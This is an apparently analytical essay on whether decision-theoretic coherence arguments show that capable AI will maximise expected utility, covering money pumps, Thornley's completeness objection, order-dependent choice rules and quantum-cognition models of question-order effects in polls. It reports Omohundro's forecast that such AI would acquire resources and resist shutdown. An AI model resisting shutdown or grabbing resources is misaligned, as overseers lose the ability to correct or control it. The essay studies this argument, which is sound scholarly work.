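# Do coherence arguments for goal-directed AI survive order-dependent preferences?

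## The argument that capable AI will maximize expected utility

Coherence arguments come from decision theory, the study of how agents choose and ought to choose. They conclude that an agent whose preferences or beliefs do not fit together in certain ways will make choices that leave it worse off by its own standards. Since about 2007, writers on AI safety have used these arguments to predict that a capable enough AI system will stop making such choices and will then act like an expected utility maximizer, an agent whose choices fit one utility function and one set of probabilities. Many of these writers add that such an agent would gather resources and resist shutdown, so the prediction is an important part of the case for worrying about advanced AI.

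The arguments assume that an agent has one set of preferences, whatever order it considers its options in. If that assumption is false, how much this weakens the arguments depends on which steps rely on it.

### Preferences, lotteries and four axioms

A preference here is a comparison between two options. Decision theorists write X ≻ Y when an agent strictly prefers X to Y, X ~ Y when it is indifferent between them, and X ≽ Y when it likes X at least as much as Y. The options include lotteries, which yield each of several outcomes with a stated probability. A sure thing is a lottery in which one outcome has probability 1. A utility function assigns a number, called a utility, to every outcome. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

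In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) describes an agent that assigns a utility of 1 to an apple, 2 to an orange and 0.5 to a plum. Someone offers to take one apple from the agent and toss a fair coin, giving the agent one orange on heads and three plums on tails. The lottery has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, against 1 for the apple, so an expected utility maximizer makes the trade. The scale is arbitrary, because doubling the utility of every outcome, or adding 100 to each, would not change any decision.

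In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used four conditions, or axioms, to work out which preferences over lotteries have this form. Below, pX + (1−p)Z stands for the lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise, and p and q are strictly between 0 and 1.

1. Completeness. The agent can compare any two lotteries: X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X (or both, which is indifference).
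2. Transitivity. Preferences carry over along a chain: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
3. Independence. Mixing the same third lottery into both options does not reverse a preference: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z.
4. Continuity. If Y lies between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are p and q such that pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z.

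Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved a representation theorem: an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that X ≽ Y exactly when the expected utility of X is at least that of Y. An agent that violates any of the axioms therefore has no such utility function. The theorem takes probabilities as given, like those of a roulette wheel. Leonard Savage in 1954, and Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann in 1963, extended the approach to cases like horse races, where each agent must use its own probabilities.

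The theorem concerns how an agent's choices look to an observer. Yudkowsky illustrates the general point with a hospital administrator who saves as many lives as the budget allows. An observer could infer a consistent price per life from the administrator's decisions, even if the administrator would be appalled to name one.

### The money pump

One argument for obeying the axioms is that breaking them leaves an agent worse off. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each strongly enough to pay one cent to trade for the option it prefers. It starts with C. A trader offers to swap C for B, then B for A, then A for C, charging one cent each time, and the agent accepts every offer. It ends up with C again but has lost three cents, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

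This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent when offered but together are certain to leave it worse off by its own standards. The agent has followed a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. Here the alternative was to keep C and refuse every trade. No utility function can represent the agent's preferences, because it would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A).

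A money pump can work without a trader to exploit the agent's circular preferences. *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007) describes someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and who therefore drives in circles, wasting time and fuel. In Yudkowsky's version, the preferences are over three pizza toppings and the agent pays a penny only once, which is enough to make the point. The penny stands for anything the agent could have put to better use.

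Cyclic preferences violate transitivity. Exploiting a violation of independence takes a money pump with a chance event in the middle, and Yudkowsky builds one from the Allais paradox, which economists have known about since the 1950s. Offered a certain $1 million or a 90% chance of $5 million, most people take the certain million. Offered a 50% chance of $1 million or a 45% chance of $5 million, most take the 45% chance. If we set the utility of winning nothing to zero, the first choice requires u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m). The second requires 0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m), or equivalently 0.9 × u($5m) > u($1m). These inequalities contradict each other. The choices also violate independence, because each gamble in the second pair is a 50% chance of playing the matching gamble in the first.

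Yudkowsky then imagines a switch that starts at A. A coin toss will decide whether the agent gets nothing or plays one of the first two gambles: the certain million if the switch is at A, or the 90% chance if it is at B. Before the toss, the agent faces the second pair of gambles and pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the toss lets it play, it faces the first pair and pays another penny to move the switch back. It would have been two cents richer if it had left the switch alone. If the toss leaves it with nothing, it has still wasted the first penny.

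Similar reasoning applies to beliefs. Suppose an agent gives a coin a 60% probability of heads and a 70% probability of tails. A gamble that costs one apple and pays 0.8 apples either way then looks worth 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so the agent takes it and is certain to lose 0.2 apples. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair by the agent's own probabilities but together lose money whatever happens.

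### From losing trades to goal-directed AI

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who ran a company called Self-Aware Systems, was the first to use this material to make a forecast about machines. He did so in talks on self-improving AI, by which he meant systems that understand their own workings and can change them. In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, Omohundro (2007) conceded that nobody can simply assume an AI of complicated origins will obey a list of axioms. He thought it would be a stronger argument to show that an agent loses something by violating them. So he recast the axioms as an absence of "vulnerabilities", meaning anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit from the agent's own point of view. He concluded that an agent has such vulnerabilities if it does not behave as if it maximizes expected utility. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) makes the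 same claim using the word "exploited".

He also gave an account of how the faults would disappear. As a boy he had watched a bird attack its reflection in a car bumper for hours a day over a month. He argued that evolution would remove that habit from birds that lived among shiny bumpers, but that it removes only the faults that circumstances expose. A self-improving system would look for its faults in advance and repair them, whatever its original design. Omohundro expected the resulting system to have four "drives", towards efficiency, self-preservation, acquiring resources and creativity. He expected even a chess program to resist being shut down, because it could not win games if it was not running.

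Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. An agent whose preferences violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms will, in some situation, pursue a dominated strategy.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So the preferences of such systems will satisfy the axioms and, by the theorem, their choices will fit the maximization of expected utility.
4. An agent that maximizes expected utility is goal-directed: it consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.
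5. So sufficiently advanced AI systems will be goal-directed.

Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of this line of thought, makes a more guarded claim than the numbered version. He allows that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation. But he argues that if people cannot catch a powerful AI in a self-defeating choice, it must look to them as if it had consistent utilities and probabilities, whatever is going on inside. He says this holds by default, "barring special cases". He is persuaded because many separate results, about trades, bets and the updating of beliefs, converge on the same mathematical structure, and no rival theory of choice has anything like that support.

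Each premise has its critics. Some object to the fourth on the grounds that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, so the conclusion in step 3 predicts nothing. The second premise is a claim about how AI systems develop, which no theorem could establish. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's forecast, points out that even if an incoherent agent is bound to lose assets somewhere, it won't necessarily be driven to become coherent. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the weaker claim that there is pressure towards coherence. The first premise went largely unexamined for fifteen years, perhaps because it looked like settled mathematics.

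### Thornley's objection

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that the first premise is not settled mathematics. He checked what is proved by each result that writers on AI safety had cited for it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Savage's theorem connect axioms with a utility function, but neither mentions dominated strategies, exploitation or loss. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky had named as the real argument behind his informal ones, comes closest to supporting the premise. It shows that a policy for acting on observations avoids domination only if it maximizes expected utility under some set of probabilities. But it assumes that preferences are already complete and transitive, so it cannot be a reason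 to have such preferences.

Thornley traces the mistake to *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), in which Omohundro promised the theorem "derived from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms". The misreading spread widely. Even the critical *AI prediction case study 5* treats the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as a proof that agents who do not maximize expected utility are exploitable. Yudkowsky was more careful, admitting in a footnote to his essay that it contains no real coherence theorem, only "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist".

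Only money pump arguments remain to support the first premise, and they rest on assumptions of their own. Thornley focuses on completeness, which rules out any case where an agent lacks a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Thornley calls such a case a preferential gap. If an agent is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to either pot will make the agent prefer it. But an agent may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg may not change that.

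One money pump targets agents with gaps in their preferences. Let A be the egg, B the album, and A− the egg with a dollar taken off its value. The agent starts with A and can swap it for B, then swap B for A−. It has no preference between the two options in either swap, so it might make both and end with A− when it could have kept A. But its preferences don't require either swap, and Thornley proposes a policy that prevents the loss, under which the agent never chooses anything strictly worse than an option it turned down earlier. An agent with this policy may swap A for B, but will then refuse A−. It loses nothing by refusing, since it has no preference between B and A−.

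Thornley shows that the policy never makes the agent act against its own preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from its later choices to its earlier ones. If he is right, some agents that don't maximize expected utility never have to follow a dominated strategy, so the first premise is false. The case for the other three axioms may also be weaker, because the most careful money pumps for them, in a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, assume completeness.

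### The replies

Thornley's post drew well over a hundred comments, many of them hostile. A common complaint was about the title. One commenter pointed out that the theorems are real, that they plainly bear on whether an agent is coherent, and that nobody would announce that "there are no voting impossibility theorems" just because people can question the assumptions of Kenneth Arrow's result. On this view, a coherence theorem is any proof that an agent following certain principles must have a certain property. People can use it to infer the property from the principles, or to reject one of the principles if they find the property too strong. The same commenter doubted that the people Thornley criticizes believed the strict claim, because it is easy to imagine a powerful AI that violates the axioms in one trivial part of its preferences.

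Thornley was happy to let others use the phrase as they liked, but he replied that the looser definition does not rescue the argument. If the first premise means that non-maximizers must be open to dominated strategies, no theorem shows that, and if it means something weaker, the conclusion about AI no longer follows. This seems right, and it is compatible with the commenter's point. The theorems establish what follows from the axioms, but the money pumps have to show that a capable AI would come to satisfy them.

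Yudkowsky joined the thread and tried to supply the missing steps. For transitivity, he gave the three-penny cycle. For completeness, he said that he would swap any two options the agent could not compare in whichever direction helped the money pump, and that an agent with no preference could hardly object. He relied on the complete class theorem for the remaining steps. Thornley replied that the three-penny argument rules out only cyclic preferences. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but has a preferential gap between A and C, violates transitivity without having cyclic preferences. He answered the completeness argument with his policy. Yudkowsky also argued that an agent can be dominated by passing up free gains as well as by paying out. This argument has some merit, since Thornley concedes in his notes that a rival policy, on which an agent trades only for what it strictly prefers,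 can leave it holding A when it could have had A and a bonus.

Thornley gave some ground in two other exchanges. One reader imagined an agent that passes up a gamble for a better one and then gets a bad outcome. Thornley's policy would forbid it to accept a slightly worse version of the first gamble, even though that version is better than what it now holds. He amended the policy to apply only while no uncertainty has been resolved. Another reader built a money pump for an agent with a gap between A and C. The agent picks C over A, pays a penny to move up to B, and pays a second penny to reach A. Thornley replied that an agent that foresaw the trades would have taken A at the outset, but he added that he had become less sure it is fair to assume real AI systems have such foresight. This is a considerable concession, because a deployed system seldom knows in advance what offers it will get.

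A further objection is that decision theory concerns behaviour, and that Thornley's agent will come to behave as if its preferences were complete. Every option it turns down restricts what it may choose later, so after enough decisions an observer would find no gaps in its preferences. Thornley accepted this for an agent that had made a wide enough range of decisions, but thought the process might take a very long time or never finish. The complete ranking the observer sees would depend on which offers came first.

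### One preference, whatever the order

In that last case, the agent's choices depend on its history, but its preferences don't change. It has a preferential gap between the egg and the album both before the first offer and after the last. Thornley and his critics all assume this stability. The assumption is also built into the notation, since X ≽ Y includes the two options but not the order in which the agent came to think about them.

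Every step of the money pump assumes that the agent's earlier comparisons haven't changed its preferences. When the trader offers C for A, the agent is supposed to prefer C to A as it did before the trading began, even though it has just weighed A against B. Yudkowsky's pizza eater explicitly holds all three preferences "simultaneously". For beliefs, the assumption is a stated condition. In Yudkowsky's paraphrase, Cox's theorem, which derives the rules of probability from requirements on reasonable belief, applies to an agent that ends with the same beliefs whichever of two facts it learns first.

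None of the four axioms supports this assumption, because they can't be applied without it. Suppose an agent prefers whichever of tea and coffee it considers first. We can't say whether its preferences are transitive until we specify the order in which it considers the options.

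## What it means for preferences to depend on order

*A model of choice from lists* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2006) introduces a notation for choices that can depend on order. A list is a sequence of distinct options, such as (x, y, z). A choice rule c picks one option from every list. The rule is order-dependent if rearranging some list changes the pick, for example if c(x, y, z) = x but c(z, y, x) = z. An agent that prefers whichever of tea and coffee it considers first has c(tea, coffee) = tea and c(coffee, tea) = coffee.

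Textbook decision theory defines choice rules on sets of options. Since {x, y, z} and {z, y, x} are the same set, such a rule must give the same answer for both, so it cannot represent order dependence. Representing it takes a rule defined on lists, where a list may be physical, like a menu, or the order in which options come to mind.

Order often affects choices in practice. *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality* (Salant 2011) cites an internal American Airlines study from 1981, which found that travel agents booked the first flight on their screens 53% of the time. But a choice rule describes only what an agent picks, and agents can pick the first flight for different reasons. An agent may learn something from the order, care about the order itself, stop at the first option that is good enough, favour what it already holds, or evaluate the options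 differently because of an earlier question. It may also choose at random, which can look like order dependence. Whether the agent violates an axiom, and whether it loses anything, depends on which of these explains its choice.

### Learning from the order and caring about it

A search engine puts the results it rates as most relevant at the top, so someone who picks the first result may be treating its position as evidence of quality. In *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) argue that many apparent biases work this way. In one experiment they review, people who heard that policymakers had made organ donation the default were more likely to infer that the policymakers approved of it. An agent passes what they call the static test of coherence if its choices stay the same when the context changes. It passes the dynamic test if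 any change in its choices matches a reasonable change in its beliefs. They think the dynamic test is the right one when the context carries information.

We can test whether an agent is learning from the order by convincing it that the order is random. If the order effect disappears, the agent was learning from the order. McKenzie and colleagues report that blocking people's inferences weakens, but does not eliminate, a related effect in which people rate a medical treatment more highly when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate. Learning may therefore not be the whole explanation. When learning does fully explain an order effect, no axiom fails, because the agent has one ranking of lotteries and the order changes the probabilities it assigns.

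Other agents care about position for its own sake. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, imagine someone who receives the files of two candidates in a pile, ignores their contents and prefers whichever is on top. If candidate A's file is on top, an observer would wrongly conclude that this person thinks A is better. To test for this, we can fix which file the agent will get and let it choose where in the pile that file goes. An agent that cares about position will give something up to have the file on top, while an agent that was only learning from the order has no reason to. Again no axiom fails if we describe the options fully, as "candidate A from the top of the pile" and so on, although redescribing outcomes has its own drawback. If we describe the options only as A and B, the agent has no fixed preference between them.

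### Stopping at the first good-enough option

In 1955 Herbert Simon described an agent that goes through a list and takes the first option that meets a threshold. If nothing meets it, the agent takes the last option. Suppose three options are worth 5, 7 and 9 to the agent, and its threshold is 6. From the list (5, 7, 9) it takes 7, and from the reversed list (9, 7, 5) it takes 9. We can recognize such an agent by checking that its choice stays the same when we change the options after the one it picks. If we replace 9 with 900 in the first list, the agent still takes 7, because it stops looking before it reaches the third option.

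Rubinstein and Salant worked out when an order-dependent agent still has something like a single ranking. They used two axioms.

1. Partition independence. The agent makes the same choice if it splits the list in two, chooses from each part and then chooses between the two winners: c(L₁, L₂) = c(c(L₁), c(L₂)), where L₁ and L₂ are the two parts.
2. List independence of irrelevant alternatives. Removing an option that the agent did not choose leaves its choice unchanged.

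They proved that the two axioms are equivalent. Their main theorem is that a choice rule satisfies partition independence if and only if it comes from a complete and transitive ranking in which each group of tied options is labeled "first" or "last". The agent chooses the highest-ranked option on the list, and if several are tied, the label determines whether it takes the first or the last of them.

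The proof builds the ranking from pairs. If the agent picks x from both (x, y) and (y, x), then x ranks above y. If its pick depends on the order, x and y are tied. Partition independence then ensures that the ranking is transitive and that the agent breaks every tie within a group in the same way.

The good-enough rule satisfies partition independence. If we split (5, 7, 9) after the 5, the agent takes 7 from (7, 9) and then 7 from (5, 7), and it also takes 7 from the whole list. The theorem recovers a ranking in which 7 and 9 are tied, with the label "first", and 5 is below them. So, judging by its choices, the agent uses order only to break ties.

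If the ties are genuine, an agent that breaks them by position is no worse off by its own ranking, just as a person is no worse off for taking the nearer of two ten-dollar notes. No option on the list ranks above the one the agent takes. Because the ranking is transitive, no series of swaps it accepts can leave it with something it ranks lower than what it started with.

In the example, though, the agent values 9 more than 7, even though the recovered ranking ties them. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, say of their own result that such a tie doesn't show indifference, and that a planner who wanted to help the agent would put the better options earlier in the list. By its own valuations, the agent loses 2 whenever it chooses from (5, 7, 9). It can do worse when every option is below the threshold, because it then takes the last one. If we treat each offer as a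 new list that starts with what the agent holds, it will swap 5 for 4 and then 4 for 3. An agent that ranked the unsatisfactory options by value would avoid those swaps and still satisfy partition independence.

Whether the loss of 2 is a mistake depends on how much the agent would lose by looking further. *Decisions over Sequences* (Bhardwaj and Chatterjee, 2022) mentions a standard model of job search in which the best strategy is to accept the first wage offer above a cutoff. An agent that uses this strategy satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, because it maximizes expected utility over ways of searching. If the agent would lose nothing by looking further and stops anyway, its choices still fit a complete and transitive ranking, but that ranking doesn't match its values.

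Some order dependence is unavoidable when options keep arriving. Bhardwaj and Chatterjee study agents that choose from endless sequences of items drawn from the same finite set. They prove that if such an agent always stops eventually, it always decides within some fixed number of items, so it must be order-dependent. If the limit is 20 items, for example, the agent takes tea from any sequence that begins with 20 teas and coffee from any that begins with 20 coffees, even if both drinks keep appearing forever afterwards.

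Avoiding order dependence also takes memory. Salant models the agent as a simple machine that reads a list one option at a time. Its only memory is which of a limited number of states it is in. A machine that follows the good-enough rule needs one state. A machine that always picks the best of n possible options needs n − 1, because it has to keep track of the best one so far. Salant proves that every rule needing fewer than n − 1 states is order-dependent for at least one pair of options, so an agent with 1,000 possible options needs at least 999 states to be free of order effects. This gives an agent with limited memory a good reason to tolerate some order dependence, but that reason weakens as memory becomes more plentiful.

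### Favouring what one already holds

Salant also describes an agent that treats the first option on a list as its current favourite and gives the favourite a bonus. Suppose the options are worth 2, 3 and 4 and the bonus is 1.5, so the agent switches only to an option worth over 1.5 more than its current favourite. Given the list (2, 3, 4), it keeps 2 when it sees 3, then switches to 4. Given (3, 2, 4), it keeps 3 throughout. To test for this favouritism, we can give the agent one of the options before it sees the list. If it favours what it already has, it should give that option the bonus wherever it appears on the list.

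This agent violates partition independence. It takes 4 from the whole list (2, 3, 4), but if it first chooses from (3, 4), it takes 3, and then takes 2 from (2, 3). It picks 4 over 2 in either order, but between 2 and 3, or between 3 and 4, it keeps whichever comes first. If we treat those two cases as indifference, transitivity fails, because 2 ≽ 3 and 3 ≽ 4 but not 2 ≽ 4. If we treat them as preferential gaps, completeness fails, but the agent's strict preferences remain transitive.

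*Choices without preferences* (2025) favours explaining people's choices by gaps in their preferences, rather than by a bonus they place on what they already hold. It proposes that people often have incomplete preferences and a policy of keeping what they have, which would explain why owners tend to value a thing more than buyers do. We can tell a gap from a bonus by offering the agent a choice when it holds neither option. An agent with a bonus will pick the more valuable one, while an agent with a gap will still have no preference. An agent with a bonus never trades down, so a trader cannot lead it into a loss. But it may keep an option worth 3 when offered one worth 4, and so pass up a free gain.

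Order dependence is easy to confuse with incompleteness, partly because one can be redescribed as the other. In *Beyond revealed preference*, Bernheim and Rangel propose ranking x above y only if the agent never chooses y when x is available. Under this rule, neither option ranks above the other when the order determines which one the agent chooses. Salant and Rubinstein prove that an observer who cannot see the order cannot distinguish a broad class of order-dependent agents from agents with incomplete preferences. Observing what the agent will pay for can distinguish them, because an agent whose preference reverses will pay a penny for x in one order and a penny for y in the other, while an agent with incomplete preferences between x and y has no preference in either order.

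Cyclic preferences are a different case. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has intransitive preferences, but they are well defined for each pair because the agent makes the same choice in either order. Order matters only when the agent chooses among all three options. If it compares them one at a time and keeps the winner, it ends with C from the list (A, B, C) and with A from (B, C, A).

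### When an earlier question changes the evaluation

Suppose an agent is choosing between a well-paid job and a quiet one. It prefers the well-paid job if it first considers whether it could afford to repair its roof, and the quiet one if it first considers how it would spend its evenings. It learns nothing new from either question, doesn't care which comes first, and looks at both jobs carefully each time. It isn't breaking a tie either, since in each case it would pay to get the job it prefers.

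When preferences depend on order, X ≽ Y is undefined until we say which questions the agent has already considered. We can instead write X ≽ₕ Y, where h is the history of questions. For any one history, the agent's preferences may satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the theorem then gives a utility function for that history, but not a single utility function for all histories.

The options themselves can have the same effect as a question. In an example from Rubinstein and Salant, the agent treats the first option on the list as a reference point and picks the option farthest from it. Let the options be points at 0, 4 and 10 on a line. From any pair, the agent picks the second option, so it seems to be indifferent between all of them and to break ties in favour of the last. But from (0, 10, 4) it picks 10, even though 4 is last. This violates partition independence, and we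 could not have detected the violation from pairs alone.

In *Operational Noncommutativity in Sequential Metacognitive Judgments*, Torres Alegre and Mora Jiménez (2026) propose a test for judgments that people make one after another, such as how confident they are in an answer and how likely they are to have made an error. In their model, each question produces an answer and also changes the state of the person answering. If every answer already existed and asking one question didn't change the others, the average answer to a question would be the same whichever question came before it. In their worked example, where answers run from 0 to 1, the average answer to the same question is 0.39 or 0.89, depending on which question came before it.

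This test can show that something carried over from the earlier question, but it can't identify what. People who are tired, or who have learned something from the first question, would also fail it, so an experimenter has to rule those explanations out separately. Failing the test also doesn't show how the state changed. Quantum-cognition models, in which answering one question alters the belief state, are one proposal for how this happens.

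### Noise

Some agents choose inconsistently even when the options and their order stay the same. A person choosing between two wines might pick each of them half the time. To separate this noise from an order effect, we can present the same list in the same order many times, then do the same with the list reversed. If the picks vary while the order is fixed, there is noise, and if reversing the list doesn't change how often each option is picked, there is no order effect. Noise can look like a violation of the axioms. For example, an agent that tosses a coin for each of the pairs A and B, B and C, and C and A will appear to have cyclic preferences a quarter of the time. We cannot tell from single choices like these which axiom fails. The usual approach is to assume a stable ranking and treat the variation as error, in which case the underlying preferences may satisfy every axiom.

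Choices that depend on a hidden order can also look random. Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone who buys a camera from whichever online shop comes up first, where each shop lists the same cameras in a different order. The shopper may follow a fixed rule and still seem to choose at random. Rubinstein and Salant prove that a rule satisfies partition independence if and only if adding options never makes an existing option more likely to be chosen, however the lists are shuffled. If extra options raise an option's chances, the agent is using order for more than breaking ties.

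A small survey by Rubinstein and Salant suggests that people may do this. They asked 131 students which of seven numbered papers they would read if they were a journal editor with time for only three. Of the students, 79% chose paper 1 and only 14% chose paper 5. About a fifth chose the first, middle and last papers, so Rubinstein and Salant argue that more people would choose paper 5 if there were nine papers, because it would then be in the middle. They did not test this with nine papers.

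### Which cases threaten the coherence argument

Agents that learn from the order or care about it can maximize expected utility once we describe their beliefs and options correctly, so they don't undermine the coherence argument. Breaking genuine ties is also compatible with maximizing expected utility. Noise does make an agent do worse by its own standards, and so does stopping a search early when continuing has no downside. But defenders of the argument expect a more capable system to remove these faults, which would leave it with a single ranking.

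An agent's tendency to favour what it already holds is more of a problem for the coherence argument if it comes from preferential gaps. But then the problem is the one Thornley raised about completeness, and order-dependence adds little to it.

The serious threat comes from agents whose strict preferences change with the questions they have considered. Such an agent may have no stable ranking for more careful thought to reveal. These agents also seem to be the easiest to exploit, since anyone who controls the order of the questions can influence what they want. An example in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) illustrates how this could happen without any trading. An online platform sells five products to customers who choose by position alone half of the time. The other half of the time they compare the products, but find each one more attractive the higher it is on the list.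 If the platform lists its most profitable products first, the customers who compare buy the product they value most, at 2.5. The platform earns more by moving that product to the bottom and putting one they value at 2 on top, which they then buy. If the extra appeal of a high position reflects neither information nor something the customers care about, the rearrangement alone has left them 0.5 worse off by their own valuations.

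## How quantum cognition models order effects

Quantum cognition is a branch of psychology that models judgments with the probability theory physicists developed for quantum mechanics. In physics, the order in which someone measures two properties of a particle can affect the results, and psychologists had found that the order of survey questions can similarly affect the answers. Psychologists in this field use only the mathematics from physics. In *Can quantum probability provide a new direction for cognitive modeling?*, Pothos and Busemeyer (2013) say they are agnostic about whether quantum physics plays any part in how the brain works.

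### Answers as directions

The model represents an agent's opinions by a belief state, which gives the agent's probabilities for every question. In the simplest version, the belief state is an arrow of length 1 on a flat page. A yes/no question is a pair of perpendicular directions on the same page, one for "yes" and one for "no". Two rules connect the arrow to the answers.

1. Probability. To find the probability of an answer, we project the arrow onto that answer's direction, as if casting its shadow there, and square the length of the shadow. If the angle between the arrow and the direction is θ, the shadow has length cos θ and the probability is cos²θ. The probabilities of "yes" and "no" add up to 1, by Pythagoras' theorem.
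2. Change. When the agent gives an answer, the arrow moves to that answer's direction and has length 1 again. If someone repeats the question immediately, the agent is certain to give the same answer.

Suppose the arrow starts at 0°, "yes" to question A lies at 30°, and "yes" to question B lies at 75°. If A comes first, the agent answers "yes" with probability cos²30° = 0.75. The arrow moves to 30°, which is 45° away from "yes" to B, so the agent answers "yes" again with probability cos²45° = 0.5. The probability of "yes" to both is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. If B comes first, the agent answers "yes" with probability cos²75°, or about 0.067. The arrow moves to 75°, and "yes" to A then has probability 0.5. The probability of "yes" to both is about 0.033. Asking A first makes two "yes" answers about eleven times as likely, because A's "yes" direction lies between the starting state and B's.

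| Answers | A asked first | B asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 0.375 | 0.033 |
| Yes to A, no to B | 0.375 | 0.467 |
| No to A, yes to B | 0.125 | 0.033 |
| No to both | 0.125 | 0.467 |

A and B are incompatible questions, meaning the agent cannot be certain of both answers at once. When the arrow lies along "yes" to A, the agent is certain about A but has an even chance of giving either answer to B. After answering B, the agent is certain about B but no longer certain about A. If both questions used the same pair of directions, they would be compatible and their order would make no difference.

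Ordinary probability theory treats "A and B" and "B and A" as the same event. It assumes that an agent unsure of its opinion already has one but doesn't know it, like a player who hasn't yet looked at a card. Asking A first should therefore not change the total probability of "yes" to B, summed over the answers to A. In the example, however, that probability is 0.067 when B comes first and 0.375 + 0.125 = 0.5 when B comes second. Physicists call this kind of difference interference. For incompatible questions, the model assigns probabilities only to "A and then B" or "B and then A", not to "A and B".

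### The QQ equality

Being able to produce an order effect is not much of an achievement, since we can choose the angles to suit the data. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, looked for a prediction that would hold whatever the angles were. They found one and named it the QQ equality, short for "quantum question". The probability of giving different answers to the two questions must be the same in both orders:

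P(A yes, then B no) + P(A no, then B yes) = P(B yes, then A no) + P(B no, then A yes)

In the example, the left side is 0.375 + 0.125 = 0.5 and the right side is 0.033 + 0.467 = 0.5. On a flat page, the arrow lies along one of the first question's directions after the first answer, so the chance that the second answer matches the first depends only on the angle between the two "yes" directions. That angle is the same in either order, so the two sides are equal.

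The equality also holds when the belief state has any number of dimensions and each answer is a plane or a larger space instead of a single direction. Let ψ be the belief state, let P be the operation of projecting onto "yes" to A, let Q be the same for B, and let I be the operation that changes nothing, so that I − P projects onto "no" to A. The probability of "yes" to A and then "yes" to B is the squared length of QPψ, which equals ⟨ψ, PQPψ⟩. Adding the matching term for two "no" answers gives ⟨ψ, Mψ⟩, where

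M = PQP + (I − P)(I − Q)(I − P) = I − P − Q + PQ + QP.

Swapping P and Q leaves M unchanged, so the probability that the two answers match is the same in both orders. The proof assumes that only the first answer changes the belief state before the second question.

### Clinton, Gore and seventy surveys

In September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half were asked about Clinton first, and half about Gore first. For Clinton, 50% said yes when his question came first and 57% when it came second. For Gore, 68% said yes when his question came first and 60% when it came second. Gore's lead was 18 points in answers to the first question and 3 points in answers to the second.

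Wang and Busemeyer tested the QQ equality on the 879 respondents who answered "yes" or "no" to both questions. The share who called both Clinton and Gore honest was 49.0% when the Clinton question came first and 56.3% when the Gore question came first, so the order clearly mattered. But the share who said "yes" to one question and "no" to the other was 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other, and the equality requires these two shares to be equal.

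Two more Gallup polls passed the test. In one, about Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole, the gap between the two men was wider when the question about each came second. In the other, about hostility between white and black Americans, respondents judged each group more hostile when the question about it came second. Two laboratory experiments also passed, but with only 224 participants each, they were very unlikely to fail. In one, even a 7.6-point difference between the shares was not statistically significant.

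A poll about the disgraced baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson violated the equality by a wide margin. When asked whether each man should be eligible for the Hall of Fame, 34% of respondents gave different answers for the two men if Rose came first, and 19% did if Jackson came first. Wang and Busemeyer point out that the interviewers described each player's offence just before asking about him, so something other than the first answer changed the belief state. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) objects that each description could count as part of its question, in which case the equality should hold for the two longer questions. Wang and Busemeyer's explanation does follow from the condition in the proof, but the poll's results had been public since 2002, so they did not predict the violation in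 advance.

Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) then ran a much larger test of the equality in *Context effects produced by question orders reveal quantum nature of human judgments*, using 70 nationally representative surveys, each with between 651 and 3,006 participants, and two laboratory experiments. They found strong support for it. Some surveys are weaker evidence than others, because a pair of questions with no order effect satisfies the equality automatically. A survey of 1,000 people will also usually miss a departure of less than about five points. Still, a consistent departure in one direction should have shown up across so many surveys, and few psychological theories make a numerical prediction that could fail so easily.

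### Settled opinions can pass the same test

Whether this result favours quantum models depends on whether ordinary probability can explain it too. An ordinary model can produce order effects if its probabilities depend on which question came first. *What Is Rational and Irrational in Human Decision Making* (2021), a paper sympathetic to quantum models, dismisses this approach because it would fit any result equally well. Wang, Solloway and colleagues therefore challenged other researchers to find an ordinary model that explains the equality.

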